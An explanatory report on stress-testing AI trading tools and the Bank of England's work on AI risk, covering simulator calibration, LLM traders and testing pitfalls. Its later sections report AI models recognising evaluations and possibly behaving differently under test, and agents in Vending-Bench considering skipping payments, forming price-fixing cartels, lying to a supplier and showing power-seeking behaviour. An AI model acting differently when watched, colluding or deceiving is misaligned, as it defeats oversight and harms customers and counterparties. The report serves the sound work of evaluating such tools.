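The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, replied that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent", according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. She still criticised mainly the Treasury, which had not yet brought large AI and cloud companies under a new oversight regime.

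The letter shows that the Bank was doing more than waiting. But the committee had asked for stress tests to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks, and Breeden didn't commit to one. The simulations come closest, but they are research into how agents behave and don't test the tools that firms use.

The Bank argues that it can go slowly because these tools don't yet matter much to the financial system. Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Breeden came to a similar conclusion in her letter six months later, but warned that the risks could grow rapidly. The Bank's first test of the whole financial system took about a year and a half, so it would have to start an AI test well before the tools became important.

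### How a system-wide exercise works

The Bank calls such a test a system-wide exploratory scenario. The first ran in 2023 and 2024 with about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms, and had two rounds:

1. The Bank sends all the firms the same scenario, such as a sudden rise in interest rates. Each firm works out its losses and says what it would buy, sell or borrow in response.
2. The Bank combines the answers and looks for plans that can't all work. Several funds may intend to sell bonds when few firms intend to buy, or an insurer may expect a loan that its bank would refuse.
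3. The Bank changes the scenario to include the effects of these plans and sends it out again.
4. The firms say what they would do now, and the Bank estimates the combined effect.

An ordinary bank stress test can miss this interaction because each bank starts from the same economic conditions and may assume it can sell its assets at the scenario's prices.

A simple calculation shows why the second round helps and where two rounds may fall short. Suppose bond prices fall by 5%, firms sell £1 billion of bonds for each percentage point of the fall, and each £1 billion lowers prices by another 0.4 points. In the first round, firms sell £5 billion, which adds 2 points. The second round therefore starts with a fall of 7%. Firms now sell £7 billion in total, and the estimated fall becomes 5 + 2.8 = 7.8%. If the process continued, the fall would approach

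**5 / (1 − 0.4) = 8.3%**

Two rounds of selling capture most of the final fall. But if AI tools made the firms sell twice as much for each percentage point of decline, the final fall would be 5 / (1 − 0.8) = 25%, while the estimate after two rounds would be only 12.2%. The two-round estimate is least accurate when firms react strongly to one another, which is the main worry about AI trading. A simulated market can run thousands of rounds instead of two.

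The method would also have to change to cover AI tools. A human fund manager can fill in a form about what they would sell, but a firm that let an AI tool decide would have to run the tool on a version of the scenario with headlines and minute-by-minute prices. The Bank would have to ask each firm which model and supplier it uses, because firms with the same tool may give nearly identical answers.

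AI turmoil is one option for the Bank of England's next exercise, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report from October. One source said no decision had been made, and another said there were alternatives. The current exercise examines how a severe global downturn would spread through private markets, such as private lending to companies. Its scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies, but this tests participating firms' investments in AI, not the decisions their AI tools make.

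### Project Logos

The Bank is studying herding through Project Logos, a joint project with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the 4 June launch announcement, describes an agent-based model in which LLMs act as portfolio managers. The researchers will give LLMs and simple rule-based managers the same conditions and compare how they divide money among investments. They want to find out what makes the LLMs' decisions more or less alike.

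The comparison with rule-based managers helps identify why LLMs sell together after bad news. If the rule-based managers sell too, the news itself may explain the selling; if they don't, the cause is more likely to be a shared model, prompt or way of reading the news. The researchers also plan to examine whether LLMs make a crisis worse and to test ways to change their behaviour, according to BIS's *Project Logos*. The planned results include the simulator's design and measures that others can reuse.

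Project Logos is about portfolio allocation, so its results may be of little use for understanding a crash that lasts only minutes. A portfolio manager might reconsider its holdings once a day, while the agents that crashed Wang and Saxena's simulated market made decisions every four minutes. The project will also need to vary its models and prompts widely before anyone can infer much from its results about the tools that firms use.

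### Who should stop the trading?

The simulations could also help regulators decide what to do about herding. In *Agents of change*, a speech given in Sintra on 29 June 2026, Breeden asked whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. According to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026), this was the first time she had signalled a need for AI-specific regulation. The FCA was more cautious in October, when its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs that its priority was to make full use of its existing powers.

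Firms' own kill functions are a much older idea. In a 2024 speech, Hall said that trading algorithms need internal limits and a kill switch under human control, and that a manager who uses a complex algorithm is responsible for the harm it does. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* quotes him as saying that the manager needs more than a simplified understanding of how the algorithm behaves. These safeguards may be enough when one algorithm goes wrong. But when many algorithms act alike, each manager may see a tool that is sensibly cutting losses and have no reason to stop it.

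A market-wide switch would solve that problem but create others. Someone would have to decide when to use it, perhaps within seconds. If it also stopped the AI tools that were buying, prices could fall further. Traders who expected it to stop the market might rush to sell first. Testers could examine these effects in a simulated market by varying the trigger and the share of AI traders.

Breeden also suggested building public policy objectives into agents' own goals. For example, a trading agent might sell more slowly in a crisis, even if its owner got a slightly worse result. A firm probably wouldn't choose this voluntarily, since it would bear the loss while the whole market benefited. If all firms had to do it, each might avoid more losses in a crash than it gave up in normal times, and simulations could estimate whether that is true.

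### New warnings in November 2026

By November, the warnings had become more specific. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall as saying that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. A test that counts only sales could easily miss the threat to liquidity, because a small sale can cause a large fall in prices if AI market makers all withdraw their offers to buy.

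The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited. The committee wants safeguards to grow as firms give their agents more authority. It also warns that agents could speed up the movement of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond.

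Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised the same danger on 16 November, warning that legitimate agents acting for a bank's customers could accelerate a run and overwhelm the usual safeguards, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. A bank may also be unable to confirm that a customer has authorised an agent trying to use their account. Barr also listed herding and market manipulation by self-learning algorithms as risks.

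Testing for an AI-driven bank run would require a simulated payment system and thousands of agents acting for depositors, which a simulated market of portfolio managers doesn't include. The European Central Bank's working paper on fund redemptions is a starting point, but its investors decide only once per round. In a bank run, agents may check for news every few minutes, and a withdrawal limit may lead them to withdraw money sooner.

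### Tests of cyber defence

The AI test that the Bank has scheduled instead covers cyber and operational resilience. It will take place in 2027 and include a scenario with frontier AI (the most capable models), according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to disruption and restore services such as payments. The Bank has reason to treat this as urgent, because 88% of firms that responded to its joint survey with the FCA expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

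The British activities that involve AI therefore test quite different things:

| Activity | What it examines | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private markets exercise | How a downturn spreads, including a fall in AI valuations | Due to finish in 2027 |
| Next system-wide exercise | Possibly turmoil caused by AI | No decision reported |
| Project Logos | Behaviour of LLM portfolio managers | Under way |
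| Authorities' exercise | How authorities coordinate during several frontier AI incidents | Planned for December 2026 |
| Cyber and operational stress test | Disruption linked to frontier AI | Planned for 2027 |

The G7's planned simulations of AI attacks on banks also test cyber defence. In these exercises, AI is the attacker or the cause of a failure, and banks try to keep their services running. A bank could do well in all of them and still use a lending tool that misjudges borrowers in a recession.

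## How is a simulator's realism checked?

Readers of a simulated stress test need to know whether real traders would have reacted as the simulated ones did. Nobody can check this directly for a crisis that hasn't happened, so designers start by comparing the simulator with a real market and adjusting it until the two look alike.

### Calibration step by step

Calibration means setting a simulator's parameters so that its output matches chosen features of real data. The parameters might include how often market makers cancel their orders or how strongly some traders follow trends. A common method has four steps:

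1. Choose some features of the real data, such as volatility, and calculate them.
2. Run the simulator several times with a first guess at the parameters.
3. Calculate the same features from the simulated data and combine the gaps into one number, the distance.
4. Change the parameters and repeat until the distance stops falling.

The distance is usually a weighted sum:

**distance = Σ wᵢ × |simulated featureᵢ − real featureᵢ|**

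The weight wᵢ is smaller for a feature that varies a lot between samples of real data, because a gap in it may be due to chance. *Correlation emergence in two coupled simulated limit order books* (2024) describes this kind of matching as quick and reliable, especially when there are more features than parameters.

Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues at Imperial College London and the software company Simudyne used this method in *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (2024). Their model of the market for E-Mini futures has 140 traders of five kinds, and each step represents a tenth of a second. They fitted seven parameters separately for each of four days in May 2010. Simulating a day takes 324,000 steps, so they trained a machine-learning model to predict the distance for a given set of parameters. They used its predictions to find a promising set of values,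 then ran the simulator on a grid of values around it.

### The usual statistical regularities

Economists use the term "stylised facts" for regularities that appear in most markets and periods. The mathematician Rama Cont compiled a well-known list, which *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (2023) re-examines. Designers often check these:

| Regularity | How to measure it | Usual result |
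|---|---|---|
| Large price moves are more frequent than a normal distribution implies | Kurtosis: the average fourth power of the returns' deviations from their mean, divided by the squared variance | Above 3, the value for a normal distribution |
| Volatility clusters, so large moves tend to follow large moves in either direction | Correlation between squared returns and earlier squared returns | Positive, and declining slowly as the time between them grows |
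| Successive returns are almost uncorrelated | Correlation between each return and the previous one | Near zero, though often slightly negative over a second or two |
| Large falls are more common than equally large rises | Comparison of the largest falls and rises | Larger falls |

Real markets have had many daily moves of more than five standard deviations. If daily returns followed a normal distribution, a move that large would happen about once in 7,000 years.

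A few extreme days can dominate the kurtosis, so Gao and colleagues used the Hill estimator instead. It takes the largest moves, divides each by the largest move outside that group, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The inverse of this average is the tail index, α. The probability of a move larger than x is roughly proportional to x^(−α). With α = 3, moves of more than 10% are about an eighth as common as moves of more than 5%.

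A model can match these features loosely and still count as calibrated. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), the simulated volatility is 17–20% a year against a target of 14–20%, and the kurtosis is 4.5–8.9 against 4–10. The paper stresses that the parameters are calibrated, not formally estimated.

Gao and colleagues tested their fit more formally by resampling the real data many times and noting the distance that 95% of the samples stayed within. On 5 May, only 8% of the simulated series stayed within that distance, but the model still passed because a model fails only if the share is below 5%. On 3 May, none of the simulated runs had a realistic level of volatility, although most of the other features matched well.

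### Three markets that look the same on a calm day

Even a perfect match with real data would not be enough to show that a simulator is realistic, because different mechanisms can produce the same regularities. As Gao and colleagues recount, Gode and Sunder found in 1993 that traders with no strategy could bring prices close to the level economic theory predicts. They argued that some regularities may come from the market's rules more than from traders' behaviour.

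In a small example, three simulators are meant to represent the same company's shares. Each minute, traders buy and sell at random, and the price moves in proportion to net purchases or sales. In simulator C, market makers withdraw once net sales exceed 20,000 shares within ten minutes, which makes the price impact five times as large.

| Simulator | Typical net order per minute | Price impact of 1,000 shares | Volatility per minute | Fall after a sale of 40,000 shares in ten minutes |
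|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 shares | 0.05% | 0.05% | 2% |
| B | 4,000 shares | 0.0125% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| C | 1,000 shares | 0.05%, then 0.25% | 0.05% | 6% |

Volatility is the standard deviation of net orders multiplied by the price impact. Price data therefore determine only the product of these two parameters, which is the same in A and B. If B's orders are exactly four times A's, the two simulators produce identical prices on a calm day, with the same kurtosis and clustering, but the large sale lowers the price four times as much in A.

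Data on trading volume would distinguish A from B, because much more trading takes place in B. Wang, Ren and Yang (2024), in *Alleviating Non-identifiability*, tested this idea with a simulated market of 250 traders. They generated data from known parameters, then tried 10,000 combinations of values for two of those parameters. Many combinations matched about equally well when they fitted only the price, but only the true one remained when they also fitted volume, returns and the spread. However, a correct combination existed because the data came from the same model, whereas a model of a real market may have a single best fit and still be wrong.

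More data from calm days would not distinguish A from C, because market makers never withdraw on those days. One remedy is to include turbulent periods in the fit. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) does this by fitting the price impact and the correlation of returns in the most volatile 5% of the data. This helps only if selling in those periods was heavy enough to make market makers withdraw.

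Choosing the wrong parameter settings can also lead to the wrong remedy. Wang, Ren and Yang give the example of a flash crash that two settings reproduce equally well. In one, traders send huge numbers of market orders, while in the other they cancel huge numbers of orders, possibly to manipulate the price. A limit on order size might prevent the first kind of crash but would do little about the second.

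### Harder checks

The easiest check beyond calibration is to compare the simulator with data held back from fitting, for example by fitting it to January's data and testing it on February's. This catches a simulator that has matched chance features of one month. But if February was calm too, all three simulators in the example would pass.

A more demanding check uses past orders whose effect on the price was recorded. Suppose a firm has several times sold 40,000 shares in ten minutes, and the price fell by about 2% on average. Testers can put the same orders into each simulator and reject those that don't produce a similar fall. They have to interpret the records carefully, because firms often sell on bad news and the price might have fallen anyway. Comparing the share's price change with those of similar shares over the same period removes some of this effect.

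Testers can then check whether the simulator reproduces a crisis that wasn't used to fit it. This tests reactions that don't appear in data from calm periods, but there are few crises to use, and a designer who knows how one unfolded may build that outcome into the traders' rules.

Reproducing a market's response to a past rule change is harder still, because traders adapt their strategies to new rules, as the Lucas critique warns. In 2001 the Nasdaq exchange reduced its smallest price step from a sixteenth of a dollar to one cent. Darley and Outkin (2007), whom Gao and colleagues cite, studied the change with an agent-based model. To use the change as a check, designers would fit a simulator to data from before it, change only the price step, and compare the simulated spreads and volumes with the real ones that followed. A simulator that passed would deserve more trust for comparing new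 trading rules.

### Reproducing the Flash Crash

Gao and colleagues tried the crisis check on the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. They fitted their model to that day's trading up to 12:30 p.m. and then simulated the afternoon. In the simulation, a program starts selling contracts at 2:30 p.m. under the same 9% rule as the real one. Market makers buy most of these at first. After about 11 minutes, many market makers reach their inventory limit, withdraw their offers and start selling, largely to one another. The price falls by more than 4% in less than two minutes and recovers once traders who think the contracts are cheap have bought enough. From 2:30 p.m. to its lowest point, the simulated price falls by about 7%, close to the real fall.

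The researchers fitted the simulated 7% fall using information from the crash itself, rather than predicting it from the morning alone. They tuned the selling program, the market makers' inventory limit and the speed of the value traders to make the simulated crash realistic. The simulated program sells 120,000 contracts, compared with 75,000 in reality. Their experiments show that the inventory limit affects the depth of the crash. Raising the limit to about 8,000 contracts deepens the crash, because market makers have more to sell when they give up. Raising it further makes the crash milder, because fewer market makers reach it.

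The value traders also have too much information, because their estimate of what the contracts are worth comes from smoothing the day's actual prices, which roughly shows where the price will recover to. According to the paper, the other parameters kept their morning values, but all seven differ in the list for the crash simulation.

The simulation shows that this mechanism can produce a crash of the right size and speed, and that buyers disappear from the order book as they did in 2010. This result is partly built in, because the market makers' rule for withdrawing follows the official account of the crash. Simulating a different crash with the same settings would be more convincing. The researchers say they also captured the shape of crashes in 2013 and 2016, but they adjusted the parameters again and do not show the results.

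### Reproducing the nickel squeeze

In March 2022 the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange rose from about $29,000 a tonne to over $100,000 in two days, and the exchange suspended trading and cancelled trades. *Advanced simulation paradigm of human behaviour unveils complex financial systemic projection* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated the event with ten LLM agents. One played Tsingshan, a Chinese nickel producer that had bet heavily on a lower price, and another played Glencore, a commodities trader that reportedly bought aggressively.

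The researchers report an average relative error of 13.29% over three runs in simulating the total price rise during a crisis, which was 285.34% in reality. That is about 38 percentage points, so a typical run might have ended with a rise of 247% or 323%. The error doesn't measure how well the simulated price matched the real one along the way. The real prices are also approximate, because the researchers had to convert them from prices in Shanghai.

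| | Flash Crash simulation | Nickel simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied from the real event | Path of the contracts' estimated value, start time and selling rule | News, and the roles of the two main companies |
| Fitted or tuned | Ordinary trading, size of the sale, inventory limit, speed of value traders | Program that turns intentions into orders, based on past futures prices |
| Produced by the simulation | Sequence of trades, loss of buyers | Agents' intentions, resulting price path |

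The nickel simulation's results depend heavily on the program that writes the orders. Without it, orders in the last round were at about $35,000 a tonne instead of $70,000. The researchers compared the full system with statistical forecasting models, the best of which missed 99% of the price rise. But those models used only past prices, while the LLM agents were given the news. The researchers hid dates and other identifying details from the LLM but acknowledge that it may have learned about the event in training.

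The simulator also made three-day forecasts for six ordinary futures contracts, which is closer to a fair test. On the three contracts with news, it beat the alternatives on two and came close to last on the third, a share-index contract. It did poorly on the three without news. One run of the nickel simulation took about 22 hours, so it would take a long time to measure how much the result varies over more than three runs.

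### Can LLMs stand in for people?

If a simulator's LLM traders are supposed to represent people, a further check is whether they behave like people. The most encouraging evidence that LLMs can do this comes from surveys. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), one project used GPT-4 to simulate 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at about 0.85 to 0.94 with the average effects among people.

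A high correlation between predicted and real effects can hide errors in size, because doubling every predicted effect leaves the correlation unchanged. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) gave LLMs the same information as participants in a survey that asked how accurate a claim seemed. The LLMs got the direction of several effects right, but the sizes varied from model to model. Size matters in a stress test because if bad news makes real investors sell 5% of their shares, a simulator in which they sell 50% would show a crash that wouldn't happen.

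LLMs also tend to give answers that are too alike. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a comparison of LLMs and people in economic games. On average, a random LLM answer was more probable among people than a random person's answer was. This sounds like a success, but a lack of variety can produce it. Suppose 60% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C. The average probability of a random person's choice is

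**0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46**

An LLM that always chooses A scores 0.60 and looks more human than people do, although it never chooses B or C.

In a crisis, making simulated investors too alike can change the result even if their average behavior is right. Suppose real investors sell when their losses reach a limit, and these limits are spread evenly between 5% and 15%. A fall of 8% makes 30% of them sell. If every simulated investor has the average limit of 10%, nobody sells at 8%, and everyone sells at 10%. The simulated market is too calm at first and then collapses too suddenly.

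Giving each LLM a different personality doesn't reliably solve this. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports that models tend to give similar answers across personalities, and that wording affects them in ways it doesn't affect people. A model may also match people for the wrong reason. The paper studies the realization effect, in which people take different risks after an investment loses value than after they sell it at a loss. The prompt conveys this difference only in words, so a model that merely reacts to those words could appear to show the effect, then behave differently when a tester describes the same loss differently.

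Market experiments have produced mixed results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), LLMs traded in a type of market where people often create price bubbles. Prices stayed near the asset's true value, and the traders' final wealth varied less than it does among people. The paper warns against using LLMs to replace human participants or even to pilot such experiments.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found more variety when they tested 15 models in a copy of another human experiment. Six participants forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods, and their forecasts determine the price:

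**price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05**

The 3 is the average dividend, and 5% is the interest rate. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the asset's true value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so optimistic forecasts turn out to be nearly correct when everyone shares them. Some of the models settled on the true value, while others produced bubbles like the ones people produce.

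The models' behaviour also depended on the other participants in the market. Some advanced models kept prices near the true value when they traded only with copies of themselves, but began to follow trends when other participants did. Mixed markets could stay stable in one run and form repeated bubbles in another with the same set-up. A tester therefore can't assume that an LLM will behave the same way in a mixed market as it did in a market of its own copies.

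Defenders of LLM traders can reasonably reply that the traders need not match individual people if the simulated market as a whole reacts realistically. Gode and Sunder's random traders didn't behave like people, yet their prices were informative. Saxena and colleagues argue that some LLMs may be better substitutes for people than the standard assumption of rational expectations, which doesn't describe human bubbles well. But with 15 models to choose from, one may match a known human experiment by luck, so testers should choose the model on one experiment and check it on another. If the other traders in the real market will also be LLMs, using the same models and prompts matters more than resembling people.

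### When several simulators fit

Several simulators may pass every check that testers can run. If testers keep only the one whose output is closest to the data, they won't see how much the simulators disagree. Wang, Ren and Yang define the set of all parameter values that bring a simulator's output within a chosen distance of the data. Testers can sample values from across this set, add simulators with different trading rules, and run the same tool and scenario in each.

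Testers should report each simulator's results separately. Suppose a tool causes a crash in 0 of 200 runs in simulator A, 0 of 200 in B, and 180 of 200 in C. The overall crash rate is 30%, but that describes none of the three simulated markets. It isn't the probability of a real crash either, because the three simulators aren't a random sample of possible markets. More runs would narrow the margin of error for each simulator but wouldn't reduce the gap between them. Published results can depend just as heavily on one assumption. For example, Wang and Saxena's crash rates depended heavily on the agents' shared trading cycle.

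The report should also state the assumption that causes the disagreement. Here, the tool is dangerous if market makers withdraw after heavy selling. The firm then knows what to investigate next, such as how market makers behaved during past large sales.

Sometimes the firm can act before it knows which simulator is right. If the tool sells its 40,000 shares over 40 minutes instead of ten, the fall in C shrinks from 6% to about 2%, while the falls in A and B stay the same. The firm may get a worse price if bad news arrives during the sale, but it no longer depends on market makers continuing to buy.

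## Does a tool behave in a test as it would in use?

Even in a perfectly realistic simulator, a tool may act differently than it will in use. The LLM behind it may have learned about the crisis that the testers replay during its training, or may detect that it is being tested. After the test, the firm may switch to a newer model or change the prompt, and people may ignore the tool's advice.

### Memory of past events

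LLMs learn from news articles, company reports and forum posts, many of which describe how past crises ended. Look-ahead contamination occurs when a model in a replay of a past event uses what it learned in training about the outcome. For example, a trading tool could hold its shares through a replay of the March 2020 crash because its training data shows how quickly share prices recovered, but it won't have that information about the next crash.

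A single name can be enough to make a model recall a past event. The false Associated Press tweet of 2013 reported explosions at the White House and said that Barack Obama was injured. When Wang and Saxena gave Gemini the original wording, it sold in 28% of 162 decisions. In 98 of the other 116 replies, it named the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When they replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. A tester who used only the original tweet would have concluded that Gemini was good at spotting false news, although it had mostly recognised a famous example.

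Memory may also inflate trading profits. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published trading designs, all running on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared six months of 2021, before that cutoff, with the second half of 2024, after it. The market rose by 13% to 14% in both periods, but the designs' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second. The researchers also altered the inputs, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing the prices with random ones. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same, which suggests that they depended little on the inputs.

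Neither result proves that memory was the cause. A strategy can do worse in one half-year than in another for many reasons, even if the index rises equally in both. A tool that always predicts a rise would also give unchanged predictions, even if it remembered nothing.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, found that GPT-5.6 Luna had a strong memory of past share price moves, but found little sign that this memory helped. Wang asked the model how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between the model's guesses and the actual moves was 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relation. For periods after the model's training data ended, the correlation was 0.25.

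Wang compared 43 pairs of trading runs. In each pair, one run used real names and dates and the other hid both. The runs with real names earned only 1.3 percentage points more on average, and they mostly differed in holding more shares. Luna's forecasts were no better with the names. In the replays of 2020 with hidden names, the agents held 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February and 14% at its low in March. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they had raised that share only to 42%. The agents were probably not acting on a memory of the recovery, since that would have given them a reason not to sell at the low.

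A model can therefore contain information about what happened without using it, so testers should check both whether the tool has the information and whether it affects decisions. They can ask the tool about the crisis without giving it any data, then compare its decisions with and without the names. A wrong answer to the question is only weak evidence that the tool lacks the information, because a headline in the replay might trigger recall of details that the question didn't.

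### Tomorrow's news in today's data

Information from the future can also enter through the test's own data. If a company publishes its results at 4:05 p.m., a backtest that matches news to prices by date may let the tool trade on those results at that day's 4 p.m. close. Wang tried a simple rule that bought shares after good earnings headlines and bet against the shares after bad ones. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when news was matched by date, but lost 0.07% per trade when each headline appeared at its time of publication and the rule traded at the next market opening.

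Testers can look for such leaks by picking a day, replacing all later prices and headlines with random ones, and checking that the tool's inputs up to that day haven't changed. Wang planted 48 leaks to test this method. It caught all 48 when the chosen days were days when the agent made a decision, but only 36 when they were at fixed points in the period.

Many published tests don't report basic precautions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 trading systems and found that only 50 reported a time-consistent split, in which the test data come after the data used to build the system. Even a correct split doesn't remove what the LLM learned in training.

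### What masking repairs, and what it removes

The usual remedy for memory is masking, which means hiding details that identify the event. Wang replaces company names with codes such as S01 and dates with day numbers, and rescales every share price to start at 100. Dollar amounts in headlines need the same rescaling, because an analyst's price target could reveal the company. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) masks less, replacing only company names and ticker symbols with numbered placeholders. A model given the date 12 March 2020 can still identify the crash without a company's name. Even without dates, a fall of a third in 23 trading days could identify the event, because it fits very few episodes in the history of the US market.

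Masking also removes information that the tool would have in use. A model can use a company's name to identify what the company sells, who its competitors are and how it has coped with earlier trouble, as a human trader would. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) tests how much this matters when an LLM estimates the probability of a credit-rating downgrade from transcripts of companies' earnings calls. Estimates from the original transcripts predicted downgrades better than estimates from masked ones. The difference was no larger for calls from before the end of the model's training data, which suggests that memory didn't cause it. Masking had probably removed or altered genuine information about the companies' credit risk.

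Testers can use the same comparison to separate the two effects:

**effect of memory ≈ (benefit of names before the cut-off) − (benefit of names after it)**

Suppose a tool loses 4% in a replay of an old crisis when it sees company names and 9% when it doesn't. In a crisis after its training cut-off, it loses 6% with names and 8% without. Showing the names reduces the loss by 5 percentage points in the old crisis and by 2 in the later one. If the 2 points reflect ordinary knowledge about the companies, memory of the old crisis accounts for the other 3. This estimate is rough because the two crises differ in more than their dates. For a recent model, there may not be a crisis after the cut-off to use.

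A model can't remember the outcome of an invented crisis, although it may still treat the crisis like a real one that it resembles. Another option is to test a model whose training data ends before the period in question. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a separate model from scratch for each cut-off year, on about 100 billion tokens of text from before the cut-off. Such a model can show whether good decisions were possible without hindsight. But the firm will use a different model, so this result can't replace a test of the firm's own tool.

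### Recognising a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, whether or not it remembers the event. This evaluation awareness matters only if it changes what the tool does. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. A model may write "this appears to be a test" and behave as it would have anyway, or it may change its behaviour without mentioning a test.

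Estimates of how common evaluation awareness is depend on how researchers measure it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), an LLM judge looked for signs of it in the models' written reasoning and flagged fewer than 5% of cases in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Measurements of internal activity give higher figures. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test.

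*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and prompts from ordinary use. A simple classifier using this activity ranked a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the information is present in the models, but not that it affects their behavior.

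Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. Anthropic similarly concluded that awareness and reasoning about grading seemed to have only modest effects on Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour. But when it suppressed the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness in the earlier Opus 4.6, the model cooperated somewhat more with harmful requests, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look slightly safer than it was. Anthropic also offers a more innocent explanation, that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model spots misuse in real conversations too.

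### When the customers aren't real

Awareness that a business is simulated can make a tool look worse than it would be in use. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, an AI agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 considered skipping a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". The model also described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a price agreement to a competitor and presenting it as "market stabilization".

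Andon Labs also ran other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 did in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in ten even if both models were equally inclined to collude. The gap could also reflect email volume rather than awareness, since Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents and so had more opportunities to collude. However, a larger share of its emails was also about coordination.

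AI Engineer (2026), in an account of a talk by Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson, explains that a test may show how an agent would treat real customers, or only how it behaves when it believes nobody can suffer.

Testers can check whether their tool behaves differently when it is aware of being in a simulation by running the same scenario in two versions. The first has plausible company names, uneven amounts and ordinary-looking emails. The second has the same details but also tells the tool that everything is simulated. If the tool breaks more rules in one version, its behaviour depends on whether it treats the situation as real. Testers need about 430 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in breaches from 5% to 10%.

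Comparing runs in which the tool mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't gives weaker evidence, because a bizarre scenario can cause both suspicion and bad decisions. Reading the transcripts is still useful, and the scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts remarks about a "sandbox" or an "artificial scenario" as signs that the tool was aware of being tested.

Similar results in both versions don't prove that the tool would behave the same way in use, since it may have recognised the realistic version as a test too. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) rarely found models mentioning a test, but warns that they may notice one without writing it down. A firm that buys its model from a supplier usually can't inspect the model's internal activity to check whether this happened. Testers who make a test more realistic also need to verify that it is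 isolated from real systems, because AI agents in misconfigured tests reached such systems in 2026 (Willison, 2026).

### A newer model or a different prompt

A new version of the model can change a tool's behaviour a lot. Andon Labs had seen deceptive and power-seeking behaviour from Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in Vending-Bench. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on 28 May, reports no such behaviour from Opus 4.8, although the model still joined price cartels and performed worse as a business. Twelve days later, the company reported that Fable 5 had lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer. A firm that always switched to the latest model would have seen its tool's conduct improve and then get worse within weeks.

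Small changes to the prompt can matter just as much. Wang added one rule to Luna's prompt, asking it to hold 30% of its money in cash when markets were uncertain or falling. Its share in stocks fell by 30 percentage points on average, and its largest drawdown shrank by 9.4 points. In another experiment, Luna received six headlines per company instead of three, and its largest drawdown shrank by 4.5 points, though the margin of error almost included zero. A firm that changes its news supplier after testing a tool may therefore not know how the tool will behave in a crisis.

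Testers can check a tool by rerunning the same scenarios after every change to its model, prompt or data feeds, but results also vary when none of these has changed. In Wang's study, two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models' average returns in 2026 was only 8.7 points.

If returns follow a normal distribution, an average gap of 5.2 points between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Testers would then need about 37 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between them. If a firm runs the old and new versions only once each, the difference in returns will mostly be due to chance.

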